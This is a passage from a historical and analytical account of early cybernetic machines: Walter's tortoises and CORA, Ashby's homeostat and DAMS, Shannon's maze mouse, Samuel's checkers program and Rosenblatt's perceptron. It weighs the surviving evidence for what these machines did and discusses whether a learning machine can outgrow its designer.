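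When the tortoise is one foot from the lamp, relay 1 opens. The steering motor comes on at half power while the driving motor stays at full power, and the tortoise veers off. Once the lamp is out of view, the tortoise goes back to exploring, then finds and approaches the lamp again, so it tends to circle.

The circuit responds the same way to light from any source. Boden recounts that at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, a tortoise caused great amusement by moving toward women's legs, presumably because their nylon stockings reflected the light.

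### Candles, film and notes

Walter listed thirteen attributes that a model must have to act like an animal. They included free will "in the sense of unpredictability", self-regulation and "the elements of social accommodation". Six of the thirteen, including memory and learning, belong to CORA, the learning circuit he built afterwards.

Holland checked the claims about the tortoises against the surviving archive. The best evidence is a set of photographs from late 1949 or early 1950. Walter stood a candle on each tortoise's back and left the camera's shutter open in a dark room, so that the flame recorded its path. According to the University of the West of England, nine of the pictures come from a single session at his house. A typed commentary, *Accomplishments of an Artefact*, describes several of them. It dates from 1953 or later and is probably by Walter. Nicolas Walter said that his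 grandfather wrote *The Living Brain* from Grey Walter's notes and conversation, so the book is a less direct source than it appears.

The photographs are good evidence for the basic behaviour. In one, Elsie's headlamp traces about five loops as it explores, then a short straight line, presumably because the photocell caught light from the lamp in the tortoises' hutch. Other pictures show Elsie getting past a screen and a stool to reach a light. *Accomplishments of an Artefact* also says that Elsie remembered an obstacle for a short time. The circuit does have a brief after-effect of this sort, but Holland found no clear sign of it in the path.

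The BBC's 1950 newsreel, the only known footage of the first two tortoises, is much less trustworthy. Holland found that one machine's obstacle avoidance did not work and that part of the film runs at double speed. In the last scene Elsie heads straight for the hutch, almost certainly because someone had disabled the steering. These tricks suggest the tortoises were too slow and unreliable to perform on demand for a camera.

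Holland concludes that much of the surviving evidence proves that the tortoises performed as Walter described. That is fair for exploring, approaching a light and getting round obstacles, but Holland's own findings are less favourable to the more ambitious claims.

### Two equal lights

Walter said that a tortoise would not get stuck between two equal lights like Buridan's ass, the imaginary donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. The tortoise's rotating photocell points at one light before the other, so the choice depends on which comes first. Wiener's Moth had no scanner, and Walter wrote that it would "trundle confidently midway between two targets, missing both". He acknowledged that two photocells would make a tortoise better at keeping to its target, but he thought this would make it a better missile and a worse animal, because someone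 would have to aim it first.

Walter gave inconsistent accounts of what happens next. In a 1954 talk, quoted in *M. speculatrix*, Hoggett's page on scanning, he said that the tortoise first visits whichever light it sees first. In the notes of about 1960, he wrote that this is not inevitable because the angle of the wheel at that moment also matters, which fits the mechanism better.

In the photograph, Elsie starts at an equal distance from two candles and goes to the left one, then the right one. The second journey puzzles Holland, because for the last half of it there seems to be no light in the right place to keep the tortoise on course. Walter said the tortoise leaves the first light when it gets so close that the light is too bright. But Holland thinks the candles in similar photographs were too dim for that, and that the tortoise may have bumped into whatever was holding them up. The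 photograph shows that Elsie did not get stuck, but it is poor evidence for Walter's explanation of why she switched candles.

*Accomplishments of an Artefact* puts this photograph under the heading "Free-will". Walter accepted that the machine is deterministic and should do the same thing if it started again in exactly the same place, with the wheel at the same angle and the batteries equally charged. He concluded that being able to choose "does not depend on any mysterious power". His conclusion holds for breaking a tie, which is all the tortoise does here.

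### Moderation

Walter wrote that the tortoise "seeks an optimum light, not a maximum", and *Accomplishments of an Artefact* compares this to the classical philosophers' idea of moderation. The circuit allows for this behaviour, since a bright enough light opens relay 1 and makes the tortoise turn away.

The photograph that goes with the claim shows Elsie approaching a lamp and circling it at a distance. Holland points out that the tortoise could produce this path in two ways. It might veer away because the lamp is too bright, or it might drift off its line, lose the lamp, scan for it and come back, without relay 1 ever opening. Even if it veers away from the brightness, the photocell soon turns past the lamp and the tortoise starts to explore, so the two paths look much the same. In the second case, Holland says, Elsie would only have failed to reach a maximum. A record of relay 1's position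 during the run would have shown which happened, but none survives.

### The mirror

Walter discovered his most famous result, the tortoise's behaviour in front of a mirror, by accident, and said in 1954 that he and his colleagues should have been able to predict it. The mirror reflects light from the tortoise's headlamp back to its photocell. Relay 2 closes, the steering stops, the driving motor goes to full power and the headlamp goes out. The reflected light is now gone, so relay 2 opens, the steering starts again and the headlamp comes back on. The cycle repeats while the photocell faces the mirror, so the tortoise alternates between lunging and turning.

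Reuben Hoggett's *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* collects Walter's descriptions of the tortoise's dance in front of a mirror. In *The Living Brain*, Walter describes the tortoise "flickering, twittering, and jigging like a clumsy Narcissus", and adds that the same behaviour in an animal might count as evidence of some self-awareness. He also said that the dance occurs "always and only" when the machine is responding to its own reflection, but by his own account a white surface can set it off too, because it also reflects the light.

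The wiring makes it very likely that a tortoise in front of a mirror would flicker at least a little, but it is harder to show that the flickering ever amounted to a characteristic dance. A photograph shows Elsie at a mirror, and Walter used a diagram of it in his 1954 talk, but Elsie is carrying a candle. A metal screen seems to have kept the candle's direct light off the photocell, but the screen was behind the photocell and would not have blocked the reflection from the mirror in front. The candle was far brighter than the headlamp and stayed lit when the photocell detected it, so it could not have caused the flicker that Walter described.

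The path is also wrong, because it zigzags regularly along the mirror, whereas the drawing in Walter's 1950 article shows a much more tangled one. Holland thinks Elsie was approaching the reflected candle, bumping into the mirror, backing off and approaching again. In an earlier, less cautious caption for the online archive, he wrote that Elsie "performs the famous mirror dance". Hoggett agrees with Holland's later reading and thinks the drawing is of Elmer, whose movements were more erratic.

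Hoggett also visited the robotics laboratory in Bristol in 2009 to see two modern replicas of the tortoises, and heard there that they could not satisfactorily reproduce the behaviour Walter described. He heard this in conversation and gives no details of any trials. Still, nobody seems to have produced a clear record of any tortoise, original or replica, doing the dance.

### Two tortoises together

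The same wiring affects two tortoises that meet in the dark. When Elsie's photocell picks up Elmer's headlamp, Elsie's own headlamp goes out, so Elmer loses the light that was attracting it and goes back to scanning. In 1950 Walter described how the two machines fall into a mutual oscillation that ends in "a stately retreat". *Accomplishments of an Artefact* goes further and describes the tortoises forming a co-operative society, which turned into "a ruthless competition" when someone switched on the lamp in the hutch and both made for it.

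Candles undermine this evidence too. Another photograph shows Elsie chasing the reflection of its own candle in a polished fire-screen, so a candle was bright enough to attract a tortoise. Both tortoises in the social photograph had candles on their backs, and Holland therefore thinks they were probably responding at least partly to each other's candles. He describes their encounter as "rather messy". The competition doesn't require the machines to respond to each other except when they collide, because any two tortoises that approach light will end up at the same lamp. Elsie got there first because, according to the University of the West of England's caption, it always worked rather better than Elmer.

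### Going home to recharge

The newsreel's commentary said that when Elsie's batteries begin to fail, "she automatically runs home to her kennel". This behaviour was the "internal stability" in the tortoises' names. The hutch contained a 20-watt lamp and a battery charger. With a fresh battery, a tortoise would be repelled by the lamp. As the battery ran down, the amplifier would get weaker, relay 1 would no longer open, and the tortoise would carry on into the hutch. Contacts on the floor would connect it to the charger, which would keep it from moving until the battery was full and the lamp drove it out again.

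Holland found no record that this cycle was ever completed. The photographs show Elsie entering the hutch, but a tortoise with a well-charged battery might also do that if the lamp was too dim to repel it. The lamp eventually set fire to the hutch. Walter's replacement hutch had a lamp but no charger.

There are also two explanations of why a weak battery should help. Walter's was that the amplifier lost strength. In July 1951, K. H. Fletcher wrote in the journal *Research* that the battery might be too weak to run the steering motor, so that the tortoise could not turn away. *Grey Walter's Tortoises*, which reprints Fletcher's description, raises the possibility that he saw the effect and guessed at the cause. It also reports that nobody has observed the effect in the one restored tortoise or achieved it in the replicas, though fine adjustment of the relays might be enough to produce it.

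A weak amplifier would also make a tortoise less sensitive to light. The lamp in the earlier example attracts a tortoise from four feet and repels it at one foot. Suppose that each tube loses half its amplification. The signal to relay 1 passes through one tube, so the light must be twice as strong to repel the tortoise. The signal to relay 2 passes through both tubes, so the light must be four times as strong to attract it. By the inverse-square law, the lamp now attracts the tortoise only from within two feet and repels it at about eight and a half inches. The real circuit is more complicated, but the calculation suggests why a tortoise in need of charging might fail to find the hutch. Walter admitted that, left to themselves, "a majority of the creatures would perish by the wayside".

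### The 1951 tortoises and the replicas

In 1951 Walter's technician W. J. "Bunny" Warren built six new tortoises to a much higher standard. Three of them went to the science exhibition of the Festival of Britain that summer, where two ran about in a pen and the third sat in a transparent shell that left its components visible. IEEE Spectrum and the Science Museum call the pair in the pen Elmer and Elsie, but Holland says the real Elmer and Elsie were earlier machines, which Walter's laboratory apparently took apart that same year.

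Turing found the new tortoises rather unresponsive when he went to see them with some friends, according to the Science Museum. One of the friends, Robin Gandy, joked that Elmer had general paralysis of the insane, a late effect of syphilis.

*Grey Walter's Tortoises* traces what happened to the six tortoises. A buyer took the three from the festival to Australia, where a fire destroyed two, and the one with the transparent shell later went to the Smithsonian Institution. Two others went to exhibitors in the United States and apparently never came back. The sixth was Walter's own. Holland spent months looking for it and found it in 1995 in Nicolas Walter's basement in London, according to the University of Bristol's *Grey Walter and his tortoises*. *Grey Walter's Festival of Britain Tortoise #6* (2015) records that it ran again with fresh batteries and one new capacitor. It is now in the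 Science Museum.

It was too fragile for long experiments, so Holland's group built two working replicas, Ninja and Amy, between May and July 1995 with Warren's help. Holland's later paper gives the date as 1996, but the group demonstrated them at a conference in Granada in July 1995. The replicas include some original parts, such as shells from 1951 that Warren had been using to protect plants in his garden. The motors are modern because the old ones needed constant skilled maintenance.

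According to the University of the West of England's archive, "we can be quite sure" the replicas accurately reproduce the behaviour of almost fifty years earlier. This seems right for the way they explore. When Hoggett plotted points from a film of one replica for *M. speculatrix*, he got a looping path like those in the old photographs. The claim is less certain for the mirror dance and the recharging, which may have depended on the faults of particular machines. The replicas, Ninja and Amy, are copies of a 1951 tortoise that had better motors than Elmer and moved less jerkily. Very few records survive of how Walter built Elmer, so nobody can make a reliable copy to test whether it behaved the same way.

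## Ashby's homeostat and the time adaptation takes

Walter's tortoises could not change their own wiring. If he had swapped two of the leads in one, it would have kept making the same mistake until its battery ran down. Ashby wanted to know how an animal gets from wrong reactions to right ones. His main example in *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) was a kitten meeting a fire for the first time. The kitten may walk almost into the fire, spit at it or dab at it with a paw. Later it sits where it is warm without getting burnt.

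Adaptation is hard to explain because whether a movement is right often depends on what other parts of the body are doing. Pushing the tongue forward is right when the teeth are parting and wrong when they are closing. The designer of an artificial brain therefore cannot work out the correct setting for each part separately. Ashby wanted a machine whose parts would coordinate themselves.

### Adaptation as stability

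Ashby proposed that being adapted means being stable. An animal survives only while certain quantities, such as its blood glucose, stay within limits. He called these quantities the essential variables. A kitten that backs away from a fire when it gets too hot and moves closer when it gets cold forms a stable system with the fire, much as a thermostat does with a house.

That describes the kitten after it has learned. To explain the learning, Ashby supposed that the nervous system also contains quantities that stay constant for a while and then jump to a new value. When an essential variable gets too close to its limit, one of these quantities jumps, and the animal starts reacting differently. The jumps continue until a reaction keeps the essential variable within its limits. Bad reactions therefore disappear and a good one remains, although no part of the system distinguishes between them.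 Ashby called this ultrastability and compared it to natural selection.

Ashby thought he could prove that animals work this way. He argued that if a system behaves regularly in one way and later behaves regularly in another, something in it must have stayed constant, changed, and then stayed constant again. This is a reasonable argument for the jumps, but it does not show that they are blind. Ashby added blindness separately, by defining trial and error so that each new trial is merely different from the last and no better. He also admitted that there was almost no direct evidence of such jumps in living tissue.

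### Four magnets

Ashby built the homeostat to test the idea. According to Malapi-Nelson's *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (2015), he made it in his spare time, partly from Royal Air Force bomb-control switchgear. A journal entry that Malapi-Nelson quotes dates the construction to May 1947, which supports Asaro's date. Venturelli (2016) says Ashby finished it in 1948.

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the wire's voltage depends on the magnet's angle. This voltage controls a vacuum tube, which sends out a current roughly proportional to how far the magnet has swung from the centre. The current runs through coils beside the other three magnets and pushes them one way or the other. Their movements in turn change the currents that their units send to the others.

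The strength and direction of these pushes determine whether the four magnets settle. With suitable values, all four come to rest at the centre and resist being moved by a finger. Otherwise, a small swing produces a bigger one, and the magnets move away from the centre.

Ashby could set the values by hand or leave them to a stepping switch in each unit. The switch has 25 positions, and he took the value at each position from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes, and the unit's switch moves on one position every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back. The four switches together allow

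25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625 combinations.

Ashby treated some of the units as the animal and the rest as its surroundings. Which was which was up to him.

### What the homeostat did

The simplest demonstration used one unit whose output acted on its own magnet. Ashby pushed the magnet and it returned to the centre. He then reversed the connection, so that the current pushed the magnet further out. The magnet passed the limit, the switch moved one step, and the new value happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three positions failed and the fourth worked.

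With two units, Ashby reversed the effect of the first magnet on the second. The first unit's switch then stepped until the effect of the second magnet on the first also reversed. The pair can settle only if one magnet opposes the other's movement while the other follows, so the second reversal restored stability. Ashby compared this process to a rat that has learned to turn right for food and then has to learn to turn left.

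In a more impressive test, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached values at which it settled. When he lifted the fibre away, the system became unstable again. The new values worked only while the fibre joined the magnets, so the machine had adapted to a constraint that Ashby had not thought of until he had finished building it.

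Ashby also imagined the homeostat flying an aeroplane. An ordinary autopilot keeps the plane level by moving the ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings, against any roll. If a mechanic connects it backwards, it makes every roll worse "to the very end". A homeostat with a gyroscope would also begin by making the roll worse, but past a certain angle its switches would start stepping through other values, and sooner or later they would reach one that levelled the plane. Ashby concluded that a mechanic could safely connect such a pilot at random. "Safely" is too strong, since the plane would have to survive the wrong values first.

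The homeostat cannot avoid a danger that gives no warning, because its settings change only after something has started to go wrong. Ashby counted this limitation in the machine's favour, since animals fail in the same way. They swallow tasteless poisons, and he cited a seven-year-old girl, unable to feel pain, whose mother had found her leaning against a hot stove. But any device that corrects errors will fail when it cannot detect them, so these shared failures are poor evidence that brains are ultrastable in particular.

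### Ashby's case against his machine

One failure was harder to excuse: the homeostat does not improve gradually, as a puppy does when it gets steadier on its legs day by day. In the single-unit test, it was no nearer success after three wrong positions than it had been at the start, and then it succeeded completely with the fourth.

The homeostat also loses its old adaptation when it makes a new one. If it adapts to one environment, then to a second, and Ashby restores the first, it has to adapt from scratch, which takes just as long as before. A child, by contrast, can learn what two times three is without forgetting two times two.

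The homeostat can partly get round this problem if two environments keep alternating, because its switches go on stepping until they reach values that suit both. Ashby demonstrated this by reversing a connection from time to time, and the machine soon settled on values that worked in either direction. But this approach runs into difficulty as the number of environments grows.

Suppose that each setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and that these chances are independent. The machine will need ten trials on average to find a setting for one environment. If that takes a second, each trial lasts a tenth of a second. The chance that a setting suits two environments is 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a hundred, and the chance that it suits N environments is one in 10^N. The average time is therefore

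t = 10^N / 10 seconds.

| Environments | Average number of trials | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 second |
| 2 | 100 | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 28 hours |
| 10 | 10^10 | 32 years |
| 20 | 10^20 | 3.2 billion centuries |

Even if each trial took a millionth of the time, adapting to twenty environments would still take more than 300,000 years. The real homeostat was slower than the one in the calculation, and it also had too few settings. At these odds, only about four of its 390,625 combinations would suit five environments, and probably none would suit six.

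The assumption of independence often makes the result too pessimistic. Many environments resemble each other, and a way of walking that works in one field will probably work in the next. But an animal also has to cope with situations that have little in common, and for those the calculation seems about right.

Ashby also considered size a problem. He thought a homeostat with a hundred units would have practically no chance of settling, and the brain has thousands of millions of cells. If people worked like homeostats, he wrote, "we would wait for ever" for our adult abilities. A machine that has to find a good wiring by trial can take longer when there are more possible wirings, though Walter had taken their enormous number as a sign of how much a brain could do. In a much later paper, *Ashby’s mobile homeostat*, Battle simulated a robot controlled by a homeostat and also found that adding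 units lengthened the search.

### Adapting in parts

Ashby's remedy was to let the parts of the system settle separately. He illustrated it with car number plates. Suppose you stand by a road and want to see plates ending in 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. If ten cars in a row have to show these digits in order, you will wait for about ten thousand million cars. If you may wait for a 0, then for the next 1, then for the next 2, you will need about ten cars for each digit, or a hundred in all. (Ashby put it at about fifty.)

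The same thing happens in a machine with eight variables, each of which has an even chance of being stable on any trial. The variables form groups, and a group keeps its settings once all its members are stable on the same trial. The other groups go on changing.

| Grouping | Average trials until all eight are stable |
|---|---|
| one group of eight | 256 |
| two groups of four | about 24 |
| four groups of two | about 8 |
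| eight separate variables | about 4 |

A group of eight variables needs eight lucky results at once, a chance of 1/2^8, or one in 256. For a group of four the chance is one in sixteen, and a second group of four does not have to start again when the first one settles. Ashby calculated that a thousand variables in a single group would take about 3 × 10^291 centuries to settle at one trial a second. If they settled one after another, they would take about 33 minutes, although Ashby printed a figure of eight minutes.

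Separate groups also fix the other two faults. The system improves gradually as more groups settle, and the settled groups stay as they are while the rest are still changing.

An animal made of entirely separate parts could not coordinate them. Ashby gave the example of a learner driver, who at first makes the car swerve whenever he changes gear. He has to learn to steer and change gear independently, but also to coordinate the two on a sharp corner. Ashby therefore proposed a system whose parts affect each other only some of the time, which he called multistable. Many nerve cells respond only to stimuli above a certain strength and otherwise pass nothing on. A layer of such cells can therefore separate two parts of the brain until a stronger stimulus reconnects them.

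Such a system can arrive at the quicker method without being directed to it, because four variables are likely to become stable together long before all eight do, and those four then stop changing.

Ashby used the same idea to explain why some habits have to be learned in order. Chimpanzees learned to open boxes for tokens only if they had already learned well that they could exchange the tokens for fruit. He argued that the first habit acts as part of the environment to which the second adapts. For simplicity, he assumed that the first habit had become permanent. He had some evidence that this can happen. Rats given an electric shock to the brain within about half an hour of running a maze seemed to lose all memory of it, while rats shocked later remembered it. But he was assuming much of what the homeostat had failed to do.

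The remedy also requires an environment that divides into parts the animal can deal with one at a time, or nearly so. Ashby thought many environments on earth are like this, but he accepted that the most interconnected ones might be impossible to adapt to.

Ashby later noted a further difficulty in his journal, which is indexed at ashby.info. A system correcting many parts will settle with only a certain fraction of them correct, because the more parts are already right, the more the next correction can upset. Suppose that correcting one part has a 2 per cent chance of spoiling each part that is already right. When 50 parts are right, each correction spoils one on average, so the system gets no further, even if it has a hundred parts. A large system can therefore adapt fully only if its parts are very nearly independent.

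### The Macy discussion of 1952

Ashby presented the homeostat at the ninth Macy conference on 20 March 1952. Bigelow, who had worked with Wiener on the anti-aircraft predictor, was the most persistent critic. He said the machine "may be a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what". The zoologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson did not think its searching resembled invertebrate behaviour. The radiologist Henry Quastler suggested that organisms surely had methods other than random search, and Ashby answered that he knew of none.

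Ashby did object to the phrase "randomly operated". The values on the switches came from a random table, but once he had wired them in, the machine's behaviour was completely determined. In his diary he noted Bigelow's insistence that random search had no advantage over systematic search. Bigelow had the better argument here, although going through the settings in order without repeating any would save little. If only one combination in 390,625 worked, it would halve the average number of trials. A much larger saving requires failures that indicate where to look next, and the homeostat's failures indicate only that the present setting is wrong.

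The other dispute was about learning. Bigelow asked why finding a solution should count as learning anything, and compared the machine to a box with a hole in the bottom: if you keep banging it, a ball bearing inside will eventually fall out. Pitts replied that the homeostat was "a bit better than that". The zoologist J. Z. Young said that a system that has learned must have different properties afterwards, and Ashby pointed out that the homeostat behaves differently afterwards. McCulloch then got Bigelow to agree that the mathematician Claude Shannon's mechanical mouse, which learned its way through a maze, was a learning device, and said that the homeostat was therefore one too.

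Accounts of the meeting differ. Venturelli describes a very sceptical reception and, following the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, includes Pitts among those who asked sarcastic questions about random search. Malapi-Nelson thinks the audience came round almost at once after Ashby's reply to Young. In the transcript passages Malapi-Nelson quotes, Pitts is clearly on Ashby's side, but Bigelow agrees only about the mouse, and McCulloch extends this to the homeostat. Ashby's own diary calls the talk "highly successful".

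Ashby could meet Young's test because it requires very little. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson asked whether a community of organisms learns in roughly the same way as the homeostat, and Hutchinson said that it definitely does. In that sense, "learning" covers almost anything that keeps changing until it reaches a stable state. A stricter test would require the system to do better when it meets the same problem again, and Ashby wrote in his book, published the same year, that the homeostat does not.

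### DAMS

Ashby had begun planning a larger machine about two years before the conference. He called it DAMS, for Dispersive and Multistable System, and meant it to adapt in parts. Its neon tubes, which pass no current until the voltage reaches a threshold, were supposed to cut off the parts that had already settled while the others went on changing.

Ashby found the design too complicated to complete. He eventually decided that, by his own theory, he should "throw the design to the winds, join all at random, and trust". He already found the machine extremely hard to understand when it had only ten vacuum tubes, and it grew to a hundred. Malapi-Nelson reports that Ashby watched it for two years and that it never became stable by itself. That may be slightly too sweeping, because Ashby's index cards have headings for its resting states and its "habituation", though the headings don't show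 what he observed.

On the cards, reproduced in ashby.info's *Other Index 4*, Ashby also judged DAMS too small to show multistability. If he was right, its failure does not refute the remedy, but he still had no working machine to support it. He neglected DAMS from March 1953 until August 1956, when he began making notes for a second version, and a later card reads "DAMS was built by an ignoramus".

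## Learning machines and the dispute over whether they outgrow their makers

The homeostat changed its own settings, but it did no better when it faced the same problem again. During the 1950s other people built machines that improved by keeping a record of what had worked. These machines encouraged the idea that learning, more than reflex, would take machines beyond what people had put into them. A tortoise's reactions all follow from its circuit diagram, whereas a learning machine ends up with settings that its designer didn't choose and may not know. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener argued that learning machines already surpassed their makers in some respects. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the most impressive learning program, replied that a machine can put out only what people have put into it.

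### CORA

Walter's CORA (Conditioned Reflex Analogue) imitated the conditioned reflexes that the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov produced in dogs. Pavlov regularly rang a bell just before feeding the dogs, and they came to salivate at the bell. Walter replaced the bell with a whistle and the food with a flash of light or a knock.

The circuit has to link two signals that occur at different times. It stretches the whistle's signal so that it fades over a few seconds, and it cuts the light's signal down to a short pulse at the start. Each time the pulse arrives while the whistle's signal is still fading, a little charge builds up. After enough of these overlaps, the charge crosses a threshold and sets off a slowly fading electrical oscillation, which serves as the memory. While the oscillation lasts, the whistle alone produces the response that used to need the light. Boden points out that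 CORA, like Pavlov's dogs, needs an occasional reminder in which the light follows the whistle again.

Accounts differ on whether a moving tortoise ever carried CORA. Boden describes CORA as a static box on a workbench that Walter never built into a mobile tortoise, but adds that he did connect it to a moving tortoise's circuitry. IEEE Spectrum treats the learning tortoise, which Walter named *Machina docilis*, as a machine he built. According to Holland, Walter's 1951 article on CORA discusses adding it to a tortoise, which leaves open whether he had done so.

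Walter almost certainly had built a moving tortoise that could learn. In January 1951 the journalist Chapman Pincher reported from a conference in Paris on a red-and-black tortoise called Cora. It moved towards a torch and ignored a whistle, but after 20 trials in which the torch followed the whistle, it responded to the whistle alone. Pincher was credulous about what robots would soon be thinking, but he could hardly have mistaken a stationary box for a moving tortoise. Walter also told a meeting on child development that he had trained a moving model to get round a stool by blowing a whistle and kicking the model about a dozen times. When he took the stool away and blew the whistle, the model swerved as if the stool were still there. His notes of about 1960, which Holland published, mention "another similar model" that can learn. IEEE Spectrum reports that Walter's article deals with amplifying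 the whistle above the noise of the motors, a problem a stationary box would not have.

The box is a later version. The Science Museum Group dates it to about 1953 and credits Warren, Walter's technician, with building it. Boden's description fits this version, which probably never moved.

Walter once gave the moving model two learning circuits, one for each note of a police whistle, so that one note would mean an obstacle and the other food. When he sounded both notes, the machine went off into the dark and circled there for five minutes "in a sort of sulk". He had not planned this, but it is less mysterious than he made it sound, since the two circuits were triggering opposite movements. CORA's learning is also very limited, because each circuit can acquire only one link, between two signals that Walter chose in advance, and experience determines only whether that link exists.

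### Shannon's mouse

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, built a machine in 1951 that could learn much more. The machine, a mouse called Theseus, found its way through a maze to the "cheese", an electrical terminal that rang a bell. *1952*, a page on Hoggett's Cybernetic Zoo, reproduces an account of how it worked. The mouse was a two-inch bar magnet on three wheels, with copper whiskers. A motor-driven electromagnet under the floor dragged it along. When the whiskers touched a wall, the electromagnet backed away, turned the mouse in another direction and pulled it forward again.

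The maze had 25 squares, and Shannon could put a wall in any of 40 slots between them. That allows

2^40 = 1,099,511,627,776 arrangements,

which agrees with the laboratory's figure of more than a million million, though in many of these the walls would cut the mouse off from the cheese.

Fifty relays served as the memory, two for each square. Each relay had two positions, so a pair could record one of four directions. Whenever the mouse left a square, that square's pair recorded which way it went, replacing any earlier record. If the mouse went north into a dead end, came back and left to the east, the pair held only "east". Once the mouse had reached the cheese, the recorded directions led there from every square it had visited. They could not lead it in a circle, because each one pointed either to the cheese or to a square that the mouse had last left at a later time.

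The first run took a minute or two. After that, Shannon could put the mouse down on any square it had visited and it would go straight to the cheese in 12 to 15 seconds. From an unfamiliar square it explored until it reached a familiar one. If he moved some of the walls, it had to learn only the part that had changed.

Time's *Mouse with a Memory* remarked that Theseus "isn't much of a mouse", since the relays did the remembering. That is true, but the mouse, relays and electromagnet together did better when they met the same problem again, a test the homeostat failed. Shannon had built in a method for finding routes but no particular route. However, anyone looking down at the maze could have seen the route in a moment, so the machine never discovered anything that was hard for its designer to see.

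### Samuel's checkers program

Checkers (draughts in Britain) is much harder for a designer to analyze fully. A program can look a few moves ahead but usually cannot follow the game to the end, so it must judge the positions where it stops. Samuel's program scored each position by adding up features such as the lead in pieces and the freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight. It then chose the move that led to the best score, assuming that the opponent would also choose well.

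The difficulty was finding good weights. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described two ways for the program to improve. The first was rote learning, in which the program stored positions with the scores it had worked out for them. When a later search reached a stored position, the program could reuse the earlier result and in effect look further ahead.

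The second way was to adjust the weights. Suppose the program gives 4 points for each piece it is ahead and 1 for each extra move open to it. If the pieces are level and it has three extra moves, the position scores 3. The program looks several moves ahead and finds that best play leaves it one piece up with two extra moves, which scores 6. The second score is probably more reliable because it comes from nearer the end of the game. The formula therefore undervalued the first position, and the features that favoured the program there, here the extra moves, should count for more. Samuel's program kept a tally of such comparisons for each feature and set the weights from the tallies.

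The program could do this while playing against a copy of itself. One copy kept changing its weights while the other kept its own fixed, and if the first proved better, the second copied its weights. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time, replacing those that proved least useful with others. He also fixed the weight for the lead in pieces. Without some fixed point like this, the program might have made its scores agree with each other without getting better at winning.

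Samuel reported that the program became better at checkers than he was after only 8 or 10 hours of play. He had given it the rules, a "sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features, some of them redundant. He had not specified how much each feature mattered or whether it was good or bad.

Beating one's designer is a fairly low standard, because a program can do it by calculating faster. In February 1950 Shannon wrote that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer" under some circumstances. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) reprints the passage. The machine he had in mind did not learn, and its designer could have found every move by the same method, given weeks to work them out. Samuel's result is more interesting because his checkers program improved through play while its rules and hardware stayed the same. It won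 a game against a strong player, Robert Nealey, in 1962, but five years later Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that it still could not outplay masters.

### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, wanted a machine that would learn to recognise patterns without anyone listing the features for it. In the version he built, 400 photocells detected a shape. Fixed, partly random wiring connected them to 512 intermediate units, which sent signals through adjustable connections to the units that gave the answer. The machine learned only by changing the weights of these adjustable connections, using a small motor to turn a knob for each one.

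An answering unit multiplies each signal by its weight and adds up the results. If the sum is above zero it gives one answer, and otherwise it gives the other. Rosenblatt tried several learning rules. The one that people now call the perceptron rule changes the weights only after a mistake:

new weight = old weight + (correct answer − machine's answer) × signal.

A small example is a unit with four photocells in a row, facing cards that each have a dark mark on the left or the right. Each photocell sends 1 if it faces the mark and 0 otherwise. The answer "right" counts as 1 and "left" as 0, and all the weights start at zero.

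| Signals | Correct answer | Weights before | Sum | Machine's answer | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | right | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | left | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | left | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | right | −1, 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | left | −1, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | left | no change |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | right | −1, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | right | no change |

The first card produces a wrong answer, so the rule adds the card's signals to the weights. The second mistake is in the other direction, so the rule subtracts the signals. The unit then gets the last two cards right without having been corrected on either. It also gets the first two right if it is shown them again.

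When a perceptron misclassifies an example, the error shows which weights contributed and which way each should move, whereas a failure of Ashby's homeostat gives no such information. Rosenblatt and others proved in the early 1960s that if any set of weights can sort the examples correctly, the perceptron's learning rule will find such a set after a finite number of mistakes. For some tasks no such weights exist, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert later showed in detail.

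In a demonstration in July 1958, a perceptron simulated on an IBM computer learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about fifty trials. The press made far more of this than it deserved. But the perceptron was further from its designer's control than Samuel's program, in the sense that a checkers player could understand each of Samuel's features, while hardly anyone could interpret a weight on a randomly wired unit.

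### Can a chess machine outplay its designer?

Ashby discussed the general question in his 1952 paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* An old argument that it could not was based on Descartes's principle that an effect cannot contain more than its cause. Ashby accepted something like this principle for information, but he denied that all the information has to come from the designer. A machine can also use random events, such as the clicks of a Geiger counter, to generate ways of playing that the designer never thought of. If it keeps the ones that win, it may end up playing better than the designer, who has to supply only the means of generating them and the test for winning. Ashby's model was natural selection, which had produced, without any designer, brains able to play chess.

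The argument shows that a machine can outplay its maker without contradiction. As a method for building such a machine, it has the same problem as the homeostat, which is that the search can take too long. If a way of playing consists of 16 weights, each with ten possible values, there are 10^16 ways of playing. A machine that tested one every minute would need about 19 billion years to try them all. Samuel's program needed only hours because it could detect that its weights were wrong before a game ended, and because each comparison indicated how to change them.

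Samuel's program also suggests that Ashby conceded too much to Descartes. When it played against itself, it received almost no outside input, random or otherwise. The rules of checkers determine which positions are good, just as the axioms of geometry determine which theorems are true, but someone still has to work out the answers. The program worked out some consequences of the rules that Samuel had not known.

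### Wiener's warning

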